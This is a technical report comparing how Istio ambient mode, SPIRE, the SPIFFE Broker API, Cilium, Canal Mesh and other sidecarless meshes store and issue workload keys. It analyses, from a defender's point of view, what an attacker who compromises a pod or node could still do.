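### Pods that share a service account

Istiod checks that some pod on the node uses the service account, not which pod it is. The certificate isn't tied to a particular pod either, because its SPIFFE ID doesn't name one.

The ztunnel on node A caches its checkout certificate under the SPIFFE ID and uses the same key for all three checkout pods. In the example cluster, six keys serve twelve pods, whereas sidecars would have twelve. The savings in memory and CA requests grow with the number of replicas.

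An authorization policy couldn't distinguish the three pods even if each had a sidecar, because their certificates would all contain the same name. With a shared key, however, no certificate belongs to one pod alone, so an operator can't tell a misbehaving checkout pod from the others by its certificate.

Sharing a service account seldom matters for replicas of the same program. It matters more for the four agent pods on node C, which may work for different users on different tasks. A policy that lets agent-runner reach the reports service lets all four pods reach it. In standard Istio, the remedy is to give each agent, or each group of agents with the same permissions, its own service account. That works for a few dozen long-lived agents but is awkward if the platform starts a new pod for every task.

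### Solo's per-pod claims

In 2026 Solo.io added finer-grained identities to its own distribution of Istio. The feature is proprietary and requires an enterprise licence. It is in alpha in version 1.30, so Solo doesn't support it in production. *CEL and workload claims authorization for L4 traffic*, from Solo's documentation, describes how it works.

When the operator sets `ENABLE_WORKLOAD_CLAIMS` on the ztunnel, the ztunnel requests a certificate for each workload instead of one for each service account. Istiod adds claims to each certificate, including the workload and pod names and any pod annotations with the prefix `solo.io.security-claims/`. The receiving ztunnel checks these claims against the authorization policy, which refers to them in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language for writing conditions. For example, a policy could admit only callers with the annotation `zone: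 PCI-DSS`, named after the security standard for card payments.

The workload name, pod name and custom annotation claims are useful for distinguishing workloads that share a Kubernetes service account. Solo also suggests using the namespace claim, but that can't work because a service account and all the pods that use it are in the same namespace.

Annotations are only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can write them, so the policy above doesn't keep out a team that can label its own pods `PCI-DSS`. The claims also describe the pod as it was when istiod issued the certificate, so changing an annotation has no effect until the next renewal, unless the operator restarts the ztunnel.

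Claims apply to a single hop. If traffic goes through a waypoint, the receiving ztunnel receives the waypoint's claims, not the original caller's. Sidecars and Envoy-based waypoints don't evaluate claims at all. When a policy refers to a claim that the caller's certificate doesn't have, the ztunnel blocks the connection. This is the safer way to fail, but it means that a rule denying callers from one zone also blocks every caller with no zone annotation. The ztunnel logs the reason only at debug level.

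### Delegation in SPIRE

Organizations that already use SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, may also want it to issue the mesh certificates. SPIRE has a central server and an agent on each node. The operator registers each workload in advance by matching a SPIFFE ID to a set of selectors, which are attributes such as a Kubernetes namespace, service account or Unix user ID.

Normally a workload connects to the agent over a local socket and requests its own SVID. The kernel identifies the calling process to the agent. The agent then inspects that process to determine its selectors, a step SPIRE calls attestation, and returns the matching SVIDs. A sidecar can use the same socket because it shares a security boundary with its workload. If a proxy for the whole node used it, the agent would identify the proxy itself as the workload, according to SPIFFE's specification of the newer Broker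 Endpoint.

SPIRE first addressed this with the Delegated Identity API. The operator lists the SPIFFE IDs of programs that may act as delegates. The agent attests a delegate, checks its ID against the list and then lets it fetch SVIDs for any workload within that agent's scope. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* states that the API "explicitly and by-design" lets a delegate impersonate those workloads.

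A delegate can identify a workload in either of two ways:

- It can inspect the workload itself and send the agent a set of selectors. The agent returns every SVID that matches and checks nothing further.
- It can send the workload's process ID (PID). The agent then inspects the process and works out the selectors itself.

When the delegate sends selectors, the agent relies entirely on them being accurate. A ztunnel that sent the selectors for payments would get the payments SVID if it was within the agent's scope, even if no payments pod was running on the node. When the delegate sends a PID, a process with the right attributes must exist, which brings the check closer to istiod's. But the ztunnel still chooses the PID, so a compromised ztunnel could send the PID of any workload on its node.

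Solo.io sells an integration of SPIRE with ambient mode that uses this API, and *Security*, a page of documentation on ambient mesh, lists the integration as a feature of Solo's enterprise product. In *Kubernetes Identity the Right Way with SPIRE and Ambient*, Solo stresses that SPIRE, rather than the ztunnel, attests the workload. Solo argues that because SPIRE and the ztunnel have to agree, the design "effectively eliminates" confused deputy problems, in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. That seems right for issuing certificates. But the SPIRE agent doesn't see which connections the ztunnel later uses a certificate for, so a ztunnel that attributes a connection to the wrong pod would still misuse a properly issued certificate.

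### Selectors or process IDs in the open-source ztunnel

The open-source ztunnel had no such integration when a contributor proposed one in November 2025. MikeZappa87 (2025), in *Provide Spire Workload Attestation Support to ztunnel*, a pull request to Istio's ztunnel repository, compared the two methods:

| | Selectors | Process ID |
|---|---|---|
| What SPIRE attests | Nothing beyond the delegate; it matches the account that the ztunnel describes | The process running in each pod |
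| Certificates | One per service account, shared by its pods | One per pod |
| Calls to SPIRE | One per service account | One per pod |
| Memory use | Lower | Higher |

The pull request implements only the second method. The ztunnel gets the PID of the pod's container from the node's container runtime and sends it to SPIRE. When SPIRE returns a certificate, the ztunnel looks up the PID again and discards the certificate if the PID has changed. Linux reuses PIDs, so if checkout's process died after the first lookup, another program could get its PID and SPIRE would attest that program instead.

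This gives stronger evidence for each certificate, but the identity in it is no more specific. The proposal still builds a workload's identity from its namespace and service account, and uses the pod's UID only to keep cached certificates apart, so a receiving proxy couldn't distinguish two checkout pods by SPIFFE ID. The contributor suggests that a later version could attest every pod and then let pods with the same identity share a certificate, which would recover much of the saving.

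MikeZappa87 dropped the selector method because it is specific to SPIRE and no SPIFFE standard covers it. The same objection applies to the rest of the Delegated Identity API. In January 2026 he reported that Istio's community wanted a SPIFFE standard instead. On 27 March 2026 the pull request was still open and needed rebasing onto Istio's newer code. According to its commits, a fork carries the SPIRE support for Cilium in the meantime.

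### The SPIFFE Broker API

The SPIFFE Broker API is the standard that Istio's community wanted. SPIFFE uses "broker" to mean a proxy or other trusted component that acts on behalf of several workloads. The specification is at the third of SPIFFE's four maturity levels (Proposed, Experimental, Incubating and Stable).

A broker first gets its own SVID in the usual way and uses it to open a mutual TLS connection to the SPIFFE server, which in SPIRE is the agent. The server accepts only brokers it is configured to allow. The broker then sends a reference that identifies a workload by its PID or by a Kubernetes object such as a pod. For a checkout pod, the reference might give the namespace `shop`, the pod's name and its UID.

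SPIFFE sets rules for what happens next, and three of them bear directly on the delegation problem:

- The server must verify the reference independently. If the broker sends a PID, the server should confirm that the process exists and collect its attributes from the kernel or the container runtime. A broker can't supply selectors, as a SPIRE delegate can.
- Each call concerns exactly one workload, and the broker must not use the result for any other. If checkout and payments are on the same node, the broker has to use checkout's SVID for the client side of the connection and payments' SVID for the server side.
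- When a workload stops, the server must stop sending credentials for it and the broker must delete everything it received, including any copies on disk. If the reference gave both a name and a UID, a new pod with the old name counts as a different workload.

The server applies the first rule, so that rule still holds when the broker is compromised. The others work only if the broker follows them. The server can't check whether a broker has deleted a key, and a compromised broker would keep it until the certificate expired. Deletion by an uncompromised broker still shortens the time a later intruder has to find the key.

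In standard ambient mode, Istio's ztunnel generates its own keys and sends istiod only the public key. Under the Broker API, the server's response instead contains the private key, encrypted only by the connection. Two processes then handle each private key, and an operator has to protect both.

The specification also doesn't fully reproduce istiod's node check. A PID is meaningful only on one node, and the specification forbids sending it to a server on another node. But a reference to a Kubernetes object is valid throughout the cluster, and an authorized broker may even call from outside the cluster. Implementations may restrict each broker further, such as to certain namespaces, but the specification doesn't require it. A ztunnel that could refer to any pod in the cluster would bring back the original problem, unless the server's own policy or the set of workloads it serves ruled that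 out.

SPIRE's implementation began as a draft, *Implement SPIFFE Broker Endpoint & API* (arndt-s, 2026), opened in January 2026. The agent's documentation lists the API as experimental. Under SPIFFE, operators specify which kinds of reference each broker may use, and by default the agent rejects references that arrive over TCP instead of a local socket. For Kubernetes workloads, the operator must also choose between an "enforced" policy, in which the agent checks with the API server whether permissions allow access to the referenced pod, and a "permissive" one, which skips that check. There is no default, so the agent can't run in permissive mode unless the operator chooses it.

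## How do Cilium and other node-level designs differ from Istio's?

Istiod is a central service, so Istio can keep the mesh's signing key off the nodes that run applications and refuse to give a node any identity that none of its pods uses. Cilium, one of the network plugins that ambient mode can run on, has its own sidecarless mesh. The current version uses Istio's ztunnel, so the proxies look much the same in both products, but an agent on every node handles most of what istiod does in Istio. In Cilium's default configuration, the signing key also appears to be on every node.

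### Cilium's first design

Cilium enforces its network rules with eBPF programs in the kernel. Its developers first tried to add mutual authentication without putting a proxy in the path of ordinary traffic. Isovalent (2022), the company behind Cilium, presented this approach in May 2022, four months before Istio announced ambient mode. The feature reached beta in Cilium 1.14 but never progressed beyond beta.

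An mTLS handshake normally authenticates both sides and produces the keys that encrypt their traffic, but Cilium separated authentication from encryption. Cilium's agents on the two nodes performed the handshake over their own connection, which Cilium's *Mutual Authentication (Beta)* calls "out-of-band". To encrypt the application's traffic, the operator had to separately turn on WireGuard or IPsec, two protocols for encrypting packets between machines.

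Suppose checkout on node A calls payments on node B for the first time, and a policy requires authentication between them:

1. Checkout sends its first packet. Cilium's eBPF program finds no record that this pair of identities has authenticated, so it drops the packet and alerts the agent.
2. The agents on the two nodes perform a TLS handshake, using certificates that SPIRE issued for checkout and payments.
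3. The agent records the result in a cache, which covers the pair of identities and not just this connection.
4. Checkout's kernel sends the packet again, and the eBPF program lets it through.

The packet is lost because the eBPF program has to pass or drop it immediately and can't store it until the handshake finishes. TCP resends lost packets, so the application usually sees only a slow first connection. With UDP, the application has to notice the loss and resend the data itself.

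WireGuard and IPsec encrypted traffic only between nodes, so a packet from checkout to a payments pod on the same node travelled in plaintext, even though the agents could authenticate both workloads.

Like ambient mode, this design kept the workload's key out of its pod. All Cilium agents shared a SPIFFE identity that let them request identities for other workloads. Each workload was a set of pods with the same labels, rather than the pods of one service account.

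A more basic weakness was that nothing tied the handshake to the packets that followed. Once the agents had authenticated checkout and payments, Cilium identified the sender of each packet mainly by looking up its IP address in a table. If that table was out of date, Cilium could mistake a new pod with checkout's old address for checkout and accept its packets on the basis of the earlier handshake. Cilium's roadmap for the feature includes three items that would have narrowed this gap: performing a handshake for each connection, synchronizing the address table with the authentication results, and encrypting traffic with the handshake's secret. It marks all three "TODO", along with a penetration test and detailed documentation of the security model.

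Cilium's maintainers deprecated the feature in version 1.20, released on 30 July 2026, and plan to remove it in a later release. *Cilium 1.20* (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026) attributes the dropped packets and the unencrypted same-node traffic to the old design and calls ztunnel its "clear successor".

### Cilium with ztunnel

The replacement arrived as a beta in version 1.19 in February 2026 (InfoQ, 2026) and was still in beta in version 1.20. Engineers at Microsoft and Isovalent developed the integration. They kept Istio's proxy and wrote a new control plane for it.

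In Cilium, an operator enrols a namespace with the label `io.cilium/mtls-enabled=true`. Istio also lets operators enrol a single pod, but Cilium doesn't. The Cilium agent on each node then sets up the redirection inside the pods, as istio-cni does. According to *Cilium mTLS Encryption Deep Dive* (Nguyen, Chevuru and Zappa, 2026), the agent also takes over much of istiod's role. It sends the ztunnel the addresses of the enrolled pods, which accept HBONE, and it can sign the ztunnel's certificates.

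In Cilium, the ztunnel communicates only with the agent on its own node, whereas in Istio every ztunnel connects to istiod across the network. Cilium's eBPF programs still route traffic and choose a pod behind each service, so the ztunnel only encrypts traffic and proves identity, a narrower job than in Istio.

This design fixes both problems that Vibert and Chaiehloudj name. The ztunnel accepts the application's TCP connection inside the pod, so it can hold the data in memory until the encrypted tunnel is ready. The connection is briefly delayed, but no packet is lost. As in ambient mode, encryption also covers traffic between enrolled pods on the same node. The handshake that proves checkout's identity now also produces the keys that protect checkout's data.

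WireGuard and IPsec encrypt whole packets, so they protect both UDP and TCP between nodes, while the ztunnel handles only TCP. Operators choose among these methods with a single Cilium setting, `encryption.type`. A cluster that switches from WireGuard to ztunnel would therefore gain encryption within nodes but presumably lose it for UDP between them.

### Lost port rules and plaintext connections

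The most serious limitation concerns network policy. Suppose the shop has a Cilium rule that lets checkout reach payments only on port 8080. After enrolment, the traffic leaves checkout's pod encrypted and addressed to port 15008, so Cilium's eBPF programs can't match it against port 8080. Cilium's *Ztunnel Transparent Encryption (Beta)* warns that port-based rules no longer work unless they name port 15008. A rule for 15008 is much broader than the original, because the tunnel can carry a connection to any port in the payments pod. If payments also has an administrative page on port 9090, the new rule can't stop checkout from reaching it.

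Rules that refer only to addresses still work. Istio's ztunnel can restrict ports and callers itself, but Nguyen and colleagues list authorization by SPIFFE identity among the features that Cilium doesn't yet support. The Cilium version verifies that a caller is checkout, but the operator can't write a rule based on that identity. An operator who enrols a namespace gets better encryption but may have to give up access rules that worked before.

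Sources differ on connections between enrolled and unenrolled pods. Cilium's documentation says they are unsupported. Microsoft, which offers the integration on Azure, lists them in a table as plaintext in both directions, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the same behavior as a permissive mode that is on by default. These accounts are compatible if "unsupported" means only that Cilium's maintainers don't promise such connections will work. Microsoft also writes on the same page that "No plaintext fallback is permitted for enrolled workloads", which contradicts its table.

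Nguyen and colleagues confirm that there is no strict mode, so a pod outside the mesh can connect to the payments service in plaintext, without a certificate, unless an address-based rule blocks it. Istio also accepts plaintext by default, but its operators can turn that off.

Cilium also rejects a configuration that enables both ztunnel and Cluster Mesh, its feature for linking several clusters. As in Istio's ambient mode, pods on the node's own network can't enrol.

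### Azure's preview

Microsoft brought the integration to Azure Kubernetes Service, its managed Kubernetes product, in March 2026. *Announcing public preview* (Aggarwal, 2026) presents it as a middle option between encrypting only the traffic between nodes and running a full service mesh as a separate system. Customers need Azure's Cilium-based networking and its Advanced Container Networking Services. They can't combine the feature with Istio or WireGuard on the same cluster, so they can't use WireGuard to encrypt the UDP traffic that the feature doesn't cover.

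The ztunnel encrypts TCP traffic between two enrolled pods, but the announcement is wrong to say that it encrypts every packet from an enrolled pod. A few paragraphs later, the announcement itself says that traffic to unenrolled pods stays in plaintext.

The feature was still a preview in late August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Deploy Cilium mTLS encryption with Advanced Container Networking Services (Preview)*. Microsoft excludes previews from its service guarantees and advises against using them in production. It estimated general availability for the fourth quarter of 2026 in its roadmap entry, Microsoft's *[Feature] Cilium mTLS Encryption*.

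Azure always uses SPIRE to issue the certificates, and customers can't substitute their own CA. Open-source Cilium has a different default and lets the operator choose.

### Where Cilium keeps the signing key

Cilium 1.20 has two certificate modes. In `spire` mode, SPIRE issues and renews the certificates. In `internal` mode, the default, Cilium signs them itself and needs no SPIRE installation.

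Cilium's documentation from June 2026, shortly before version 1.20, shows how its own signing worked. Before installing Cilium, the operator ran a script that created a CA key and a root certificate valid for 3,650 days, then stored both in a Kubernetes secret named `cilium-ztunnel-secrets`. A second key pair in the same secret protected the connection between the ztunnel and Cilium's certificate server. Its certificate was for the name `localhost`, which suggests that each ztunnel connected to a certificate server on its own node.

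Nguyen and colleagues confirm that the certificate server is part of the Cilium agent, which runs on every node, and that it uses the CA key to sign the ztunnel's requests. Each agent therefore needs the CA key. Vibert and Chaiehloudj don't mention any change to this in version 1.20, so `internal` mode most likely still puts the mesh's signing key on every node.

Unlike istiod, the server also doesn't check whether a matching pod runs on the node. Nguyen and colleagues write that the built-in CA "simply signs any CSR it receives".

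In the shop's three-node cluster, node C runs the reports pod and four AI agent pods. What an attacker with full control of node C could obtain depends on the mesh:

| | Istio ambient mode | Cilium, `internal` mode |
|---|---|---|
| Identities available through the ztunnel | reports and agent-runner | All five, since the CA signs any request |
| Signing key on the node | None | The CA key for the whole mesh |
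| Effect of removing node C from the cluster | No new certificates; existing ones expire, typically within a day | The attacker can continue to sign certificates elsewhere |
| Recovery | Replace the node and wait for its certificates to expire | Replace the node and the root certificate throughout the mesh |

The last two rows of the table matter most. An attacker who copies the CA key can use a laptop to create a certificate for payments, with any expiry date up to the root's. Other proxies will accept that certificate until the operator replaces the root.

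At present this does less damage than it would in Istio, because Cilium has no authorization rules that refer to SPIFFE identities. A forged checkout certificate therefore gives an attacker no access that a plaintext connection wouldn't. A forged certificate for the receiving service, payments, is more dangerous, because an attacker who can also divert network traffic could use it to pose as payments and read what checkout sends. They couldn't decrypt traffic they had only recorded, because TLS 1.3 creates new encryption keys for each connection. If Cilium adds identity-based rules, as its developers intend, an attacker with a stolen CA key could bypass all of them.

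Nguyen and colleagues describe the built-in CA as "primarily useful for development and testing" and recommend SPIRE for production. Three months later, however, the built-in CA (`internal`) was the default, so an operator who accepts the defaults gets the weaker arrangement.

In `spire` mode, the CA key stays with the SPIRE server. The ztunnel requests certificates by process ID, so a compromised ztunnel can get them only for workloads on its own node, much as in Istio.

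It's less clear what happens if the attacker controls the whole node, including the SPIRE agent. Cilium's operator, a cluster-wide component, registers every service account in an enrolled namespace with SPIRE. Each entry gives the namespace and service account and has the same parent, an identity that ends in `/ztunnel`. The payments entry isn't tied to the nodes where payments pods run. If the SPIRE server uses only these entries to decide which certificates a node may have, a hostile SPIRE agent on node C could get the payments certificate. Istiod would refuse the request because it checks where pods run. Anyone who needs each node limited to its own pods' certificates should test this before relying on `spire` mode.

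### Canal Mesh keeps private keys off the node

In all these designs, the workload's private key is somewhere on its node. The cloud provider Alibaba built a mesh that moves the key to a separate server. *Canal Mesh* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which had by then been in production for a year.

Canal moves most of the mesh's work to a central gateway that many customers share in Alibaba's cloud, mostly to reduce the computing resources the mesh uses. On one customer's cluster of 500 nodes and 15,000 pods, Istio's sidecars used 1,500 processor cores and 5,000 GB of memory, about a tenth of the cluster's total in each case. Canal keeps a small proxy on each node to encrypt traffic before it leaves, because customers may not trust the network beyond the node.

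The handshake is the computationally demanding part of TLS because it uses asymmetric cryptography, in which one key is public and the other private. The rest of the connection uses a symmetric key that both ends share, which takes much less computation. Some newer Intel processors can speed up the handshake, but fewer than a tenth of Alibaba's virtual machine types had them, and those types cost about 30% more. The hardware also processes handshakes in batches, so a node with little traffic had to wait for a batch to fill. A central server with these processors can handle handshakes for many customers at once, so their nodes don't need the hardware and batches fill faster.

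A handshake in Canal works like this:

1. The proxy on the node needs to prove a pod's identity. It sends the asymmetric part of the work to the key server over an encrypted channel that is already open.
2. The key server verifies the requester and decrypts the stored private key, which it otherwise keeps encrypted in memory and never writes to disk.
3. The key server does the calculation and returns the resulting symmetric key. It discards the decrypted private key.
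4. The proxy uses the symmetric key to encrypt the connection's data on the node.

An attacker who takes over a node in this system can read the traffic that passes through it. They can also ask the key server for more handshakes as long as they control an authorized proxy. But they can't copy the private key and use it elsewhere after the operator cuts off the node. Neither ambient mode nor Cilium offers that protection.

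The drawback is that an attacker who compromised the key server would get every customer's private keys, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the keys only in memory helps if someone steals the machine, because they disappear when it loses power. Encrypting them helps less against an intruder on the running server, because the server must be able to decrypt any key on request. Customers also have to trust Alibaba with their private keys, which fits poorly with the paper's own reason for encrypting traffic on the node.

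Song and colleagues report 12.3 times the throughput of Istio with sidecars and 2.3 times that of ambient mode. These are Alibaba's own measurements of the whole design, including the gateway and faster traffic redirection, so they don't show how much the key server contributes.

### Linkerd 1 and Kmesh

Shared proxies are older than sidecar meshes. Linkerd 1, which Buoyant first released in 2016, ran on the Java virtual machine and used too much memory to be practical in every pod. Kubernetes users commonly ran one copy per host, and the applications on that host sent their requests through it. To encrypt traffic between hosts, operators gave the proxy certificate files. The certificate identified the proxy, and the applications behind it had no cryptographic identities of their own. In 2018, Linkerd 2 replaced Linkerd 1's proxy with a much smaller one, written in Rust, that runs as a sidecar.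 Ambient mode again shares one proxy across a node, but that proxy has separate keys for the service accounts there.

Kmesh, a newer sidecarless mesh, encrypts traffic between nodes with IPsec. According to CNCF's *Stable, simple and high performance sidecarless service mesh* (2025), the operator sets up a pre-shared key in Kubernetes, and Kmesh then manages it. This is simple and works for protocols other than TCP. But each participating node needs the same key, so an attacker who gets it from one node has the key that protects traffic between the others. The encryption also doesn't identify which workload sent a packet.

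### The designs compared

The sharing column lists the workloads or machines that use the same key. The last column covers only encryption, because several of these meshes accept some traffic that they don't encrypt.

| Design | Key location | Signing authority | Sharing unit | Traffic encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istio with sidecars | The sidecar, inside the pod | Istiod or an external CA | One pod | TCP between pods in the mesh |
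| Istio ambient mode | The node's ztunnel | Istiod or an external CA | Pods on a node with the same service account | TCP between enrolled pods, including on the same node |
| Cilium mutual authentication (deprecated) | The node's Cilium agent, with separate keys for WireGuard or IPsec | SPIRE | Pods with the same set of labels | All protocols between nodes if the operator enables encryption; nothing within a node |
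| Cilium with ztunnel, `internal` mode | The node's ztunnel | The Cilium agent, most likely with the CA key on every node | Pods on a node with the same service account | TCP between enrolled pods, including on the same node |
| Cilium with ztunnel, `spire` mode | The node's ztunnel, which receives the key from SPIRE | The SPIRE server | One pod | TCP between enrolled pods, including on the same node |
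| Canal Mesh | A remote key server | A CA that issues a certificate for each pod | One pod, though many customers share the server | Traffic between the node's proxy and the central gateway |
| Linkerd 1, one per host | The host's proxy | A CA of the operator's choice | All applications on the host | Traffic that applications send through the proxy, if the operator configures TLS |
| Kmesh with IPsec | Each node | None; the operator supplies a shared key | All participating nodes | Several protocols, between nodes only |

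## What can a compromised workload still do when it cannot read its key?

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a library that the shop's checkout program uses to run any code in the checkout container. The container has no special privileges, and the attacker hasn't broken out of it onto the node. With a sidecar, Istio advises assuming that the attacker also has checkout's mesh key. In ambient mode, the key is in the ztunnel's memory, where code in the container can't read it.

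In both modes, the attacker can still call the payments service as checkout, because the ztunnel, like a sidecar, uses checkout's certificate for any program in the pod. A fraudulent charge therefore looks like any other request from checkout.

### Stealing a credential and using it

An attacker who can use a credential but can't copy it has to keep control of the pod that the credential holder serves, whereas a stolen copy would work from anywhere until other systems stopped accepting it. Canal Mesh applies the same distinction to a whole node, where an intruder can request handshakes from the key server but can't take the key.

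Ambient mode separates credentials from application pods in software, since the ztunnel normally shares a machine and a kernel with the pod, although *How ambient mesh challenges the security gaps in sidecar workloads*, an article from Solo.io, says that it "physically separates" them. The separation stops the attacker from impersonating checkout from another machine, but inside the pod the attacker can act as checkout without the key.

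Stealing the key also helps the attacker while the pod is still running. A stolen checkout key works from any other pod the attacker controls, including one that isn't itself allowed to call payments. The attacker still needs a network route to payments, and services inside a cluster often have no address that outsiders can reach, so a key copied to a laptop may be of little use without another way into the cluster's network.

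A stolen key makes an investigation harder too. The attacker can use it to make calls that bypass checkout's sidecar, so only the proxies that receive the calls log them. In ambient mode, every call the attacker makes with checkout's identity has to go through the ztunnel, which logs the pod's name and the destination.

The two modes also treat incoming traffic differently. Istio warns that a compromised workload with a sidecar may accept connections that the sidecar's policies would block. Suppose the shop doesn't let catalog call checkout, and an attacker controls one pod of each service. With sidecars, the attacker could make the checkout pod accept catalog's connection and forward its requests to payments. In ambient mode, the ztunnel would still refuse the connection from catalog.

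While the attacker controls the pod, though, the damage within the mesh depends mostly on the shop's authorization policies. If they limit checkout to `/charge`, the attacker can charge cards but can't issue refunds, whichever mode the shop uses. If the shop has written no policies, any workload with a valid certificate can call any service in the mesh. Istio recommends denying all requests by default and adding a rule for each connection the applications need.

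An attacker can use a workload's identity briefly to steal a credential that lasts longer. If checkout may call an internal service that returns database passwords, the ztunnel will also authenticate that call when an attacker in checkout makes it, and the attacker can keep the password. According to Istio, before version 1.31 any client that could reach istiod's configuration port could read Istio's configuration for every namespace. An attacker in any pod with that access could have learned a good deal about which services to try next.

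### A one-hour compromise

Say the attacker takes over the checkout pod at 10:00 on Monday, and the shop's engineers delete it at 11:00. In ambient mode the attacker loses checkout's identity along with the pod. Nothing is left running there to open a connection, and the attacker has no key to open one from elsewhere. (The engineers also have to fix the library, because Kubernetes will normally start a replacement pod with the same flaw.)

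With a sidecar, the copied key keeps working until its certificate expires. Istio's *pilot-agent* reference gives the default lifetime as 24 hours, and the sidecar renews the certificate halfway through, give or take about 15 minutes. The current certificate therefore always has roughly 12 to 24 hours left. If the sidecar last renewed at 09:00 on Monday and the pod is deleted at 11:00, the attacker's copy works for another 22 hours, until 09:00 on Tuesday. If a renewal happens during the attack, at 10:30, the attacker can take the new certificate and use it until 10:30 on Tuesday. On average, the copy works for about 18 hours after the pod is deleted, so a one-hour compromise lets the attacker act as checkout for about 19 hours.

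That estimate applies if the attacker only copies what the sidecar already has. The sidecar requests certificates that last 24 hours, but istiod's default limit is 2,160 hours, or 90 days, according to Istio's *pilot discovery* reference. An attacker who used the sidecar's `istio-ca` token to make a separate request could apparently get a 90-day certificate. Operators who run sidecars can lower the limit with `MAX_WORKLOAD_CERT_TTL`.

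Expiry may not end a thief's access either. By default, Istio's CA accepts an existing mesh certificate as proof of identity when a client asks for a new one. Istio describes this as normal for virtual machines, which use a token once and then renew with their existing certificate. If istiod accepts a stolen certificate in the same way, a thief who can still reach istiod could keep renewing it.

Engineers can shorten this period by revoking the certificate, but only if the operator has already replaced Istio's default CA with their own. Istio introduced certificate revocation lists in version 1.27, in August 2025, and added ztunnel support for them in version 1.29. *Certificate revocation list (CRL) enforcement*, from Solo.io's documentation, gives a delay of 60 to 90 seconds before ztunnels load a new list. Connections that are already open stay open until the ztunnel restarts. Revocation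 could cut the 18 hours to minutes, which would remove much of ambient mode's advantage in this example, but the engineers would still need to identify every certificate the attacker had, including any the attacker requested separately.

Engineers sometimes want to isolate a pod but keep it running so they can study the attack. A network policy can do that, but Istio warns that a changed policy may not affect connections the proxies already have open, and that the proxies may need a restart. Restarting a ztunnel disturbs every enrolled pod on the node. An authorization policy that denies checkout blocks all the shop's checkout pods, not just the compromised one.

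### The secrets still in the pod

Ambient mode removes two secrets from the checkout pod, the mesh key and the `istio-ca` token. The attacker can still read everything else that the application can, including environment variables, mounted files and data in its memory, such as customers' orders. The table shows how long each stolen secret would remain useful after the engineers delete the pod.

| Secret | In a sidecar pod? | In an ambient pod? | When a stolen copy stops working |
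|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh key and certificate | Yes | No | When the certificate expires, by default 12 to 24 hours later |
| `istio-ca` token | Yes | No | Soon after deletion, but certificates obtained with it remain valid |
| Kubernetes API token | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Soon after deletion |
| Tax service's API key | Yes | Yes | When someone revokes it |
| Database password | Yes, if checkout uses one | Yes, if checkout uses one | When someone changes it |

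The API key and the password could easily outlast the mesh certificate, because deleting the pod doesn't revoke them at the tax service or the database. The engineers have to know that checkout had them and replace each one. They still have to do this if the mesh key is kept outside the pod, although a proxy there could in principle hold the API key too.

Kubernetes handles its own token better. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the API server stops accepting a pod's token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion timestamp, which is usually the time of the deletion request plus the shutdown grace period. With a 30-second grace period, a stolen token would work for about 90 seconds after the request. This link to the pod matters more than the token's expiry date, which is a year after issue in the documentation's example.

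Some outside systems also accept Kubernetes tokens and can verify the signature using public keys that the cluster publishes. A system that relies only on this check cannot tell that the pod is gone, so it would presumably accept a stolen token until it expires. Operators can give such tokens a specific audience and a short life. The documentation's example token for a secrets store lasts two hours.

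Many applications never call the Kubernetes API, so they don't need a token for it. An operator can stop Kubernetes from mounting the token by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the service account or the pod. If the two settings disagree, the pod's takes precedence, so anyone who writes pod definitions can turn mounting back on. Turning it off shouldn't affect the mesh in ambient mode, because the ztunnel authenticates to istiod with its own token.

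### Can the attacker request a mesh certificate?

Istio says a compromised ambient pod is less able to attack other workloads (lateral movement) because it has no service account token with which to request a mesh certificate. However, most ambient pods do have a service account token for the Kubernetes API.

By default, the only tokens istiod accepts are those whose audience is `istio-ca`, and the pod's ordinary token is issued for the API server. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, the design proposal behind these tokens, makes each recipient responsible for rejecting tokens intended for someone else. Istiod would also accept an existing mesh certificate, but an ambient pod doesn't have one. Istio's statement is therefore right for a default installation, in the sense that the pod has no token istiod will accept.

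An operator can undo this protection by accident, and should check that:

- nobody has mounted an `istio-ca` token in the application's pod, perhaps as a leftover from an earlier setup;
- `TOKEN_AUDIENCES`, the setting that lists the audiences istiod accepts, doesn't include the API server's;
- the application's service account has no Kubernetes permission to create tokens or pods.

A mistake in either of the first two would let the attacker get a certificate for checkout and keep the private key, which brings back the theft problem that ambient mode is supposed to solve. The third could be worse, because if the permission covers other service accounts, the attacker might obtain the identity of payments too.

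### Restricting what leaves the pod

An attacker with checkout's secrets will probably want to send them somewhere, and a mesh isn't designed to prevent that. A rule limiting what checkout may send has to hold even when code in checkout's own pod tries to bypass it. Istio guarantees capture only of incoming TCP traffic, and its authorization policies apply only to incoming connections.

Even the incoming guarantee has gaps. Istio documents that its sidecars don't capture traffic on several ports, including port 22, which administrators use for remote logins. In ambient mode, a pod could start without traffic redirection after a node restart if istio-cni wasn't ready. Istio 1.29 added a setting that addresses this, `cni.istioOwnedCNIConfig`, but operators have to turn it on.

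Other meshes have the same limitation with outgoing traffic. Linkerd's *Managing egress traffic* warns that no service mesh by itself can give a strong guarantee about it. Istio's `REGISTRY_ONLY` option blocks calls to services the operator hasn't declared. It is useful for catching accidental dependencies, but Istio describes it as best-effort and says that people commonly mistake it for a security control.

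The egress gateway that Istio recommends is effective only if something outside the mesh blocks every other way out. Istio's *Egress Gateways* lists several ways to do the blocking:

- Kubernetes network policies can forbid application pods from sending traffic anywhere except to the gateway and a few necessary services.
- A firewall can reject outbound traffic that doesn't come from the gateway.
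- The cluster's administrator can give public IP addresses only to gateways, and configure the network's address translation to drop packets from anything else.

Istio also advises running the gateways on dedicated, better-protected nodes. Its instructions include a test with a pod that has no sidecar. Before the network policy is applied, the pod can fetch a page from a news site directly, but afterwards the connection times out. Once the tester adds a sidecar and routes the traffic through the gateway, the request succeeds.

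The same combination works in ambient mode with a waypoint as the gateway. A deployment account that Istio published in 2026 describes a company that moved workloads from Amazon's cloud to its own machines and lost the network isolation it had there. The company now lets application pods send only DNS lookups and traffic to port 15008, which HBONE uses. When an application looks up an outside service that the operator has declared, the ztunnel answers with a placeholder address and sends the connection to the gateway. Lookups of undeclared services still succeed, but the network policy drops the connections that follow. The account concludes that "you need both" mesh rules and network policies. Its published example is worth checking before reuse, because it opens port 15008 only to the `istio-system` namespace, while the gateway appears to run in `production`.

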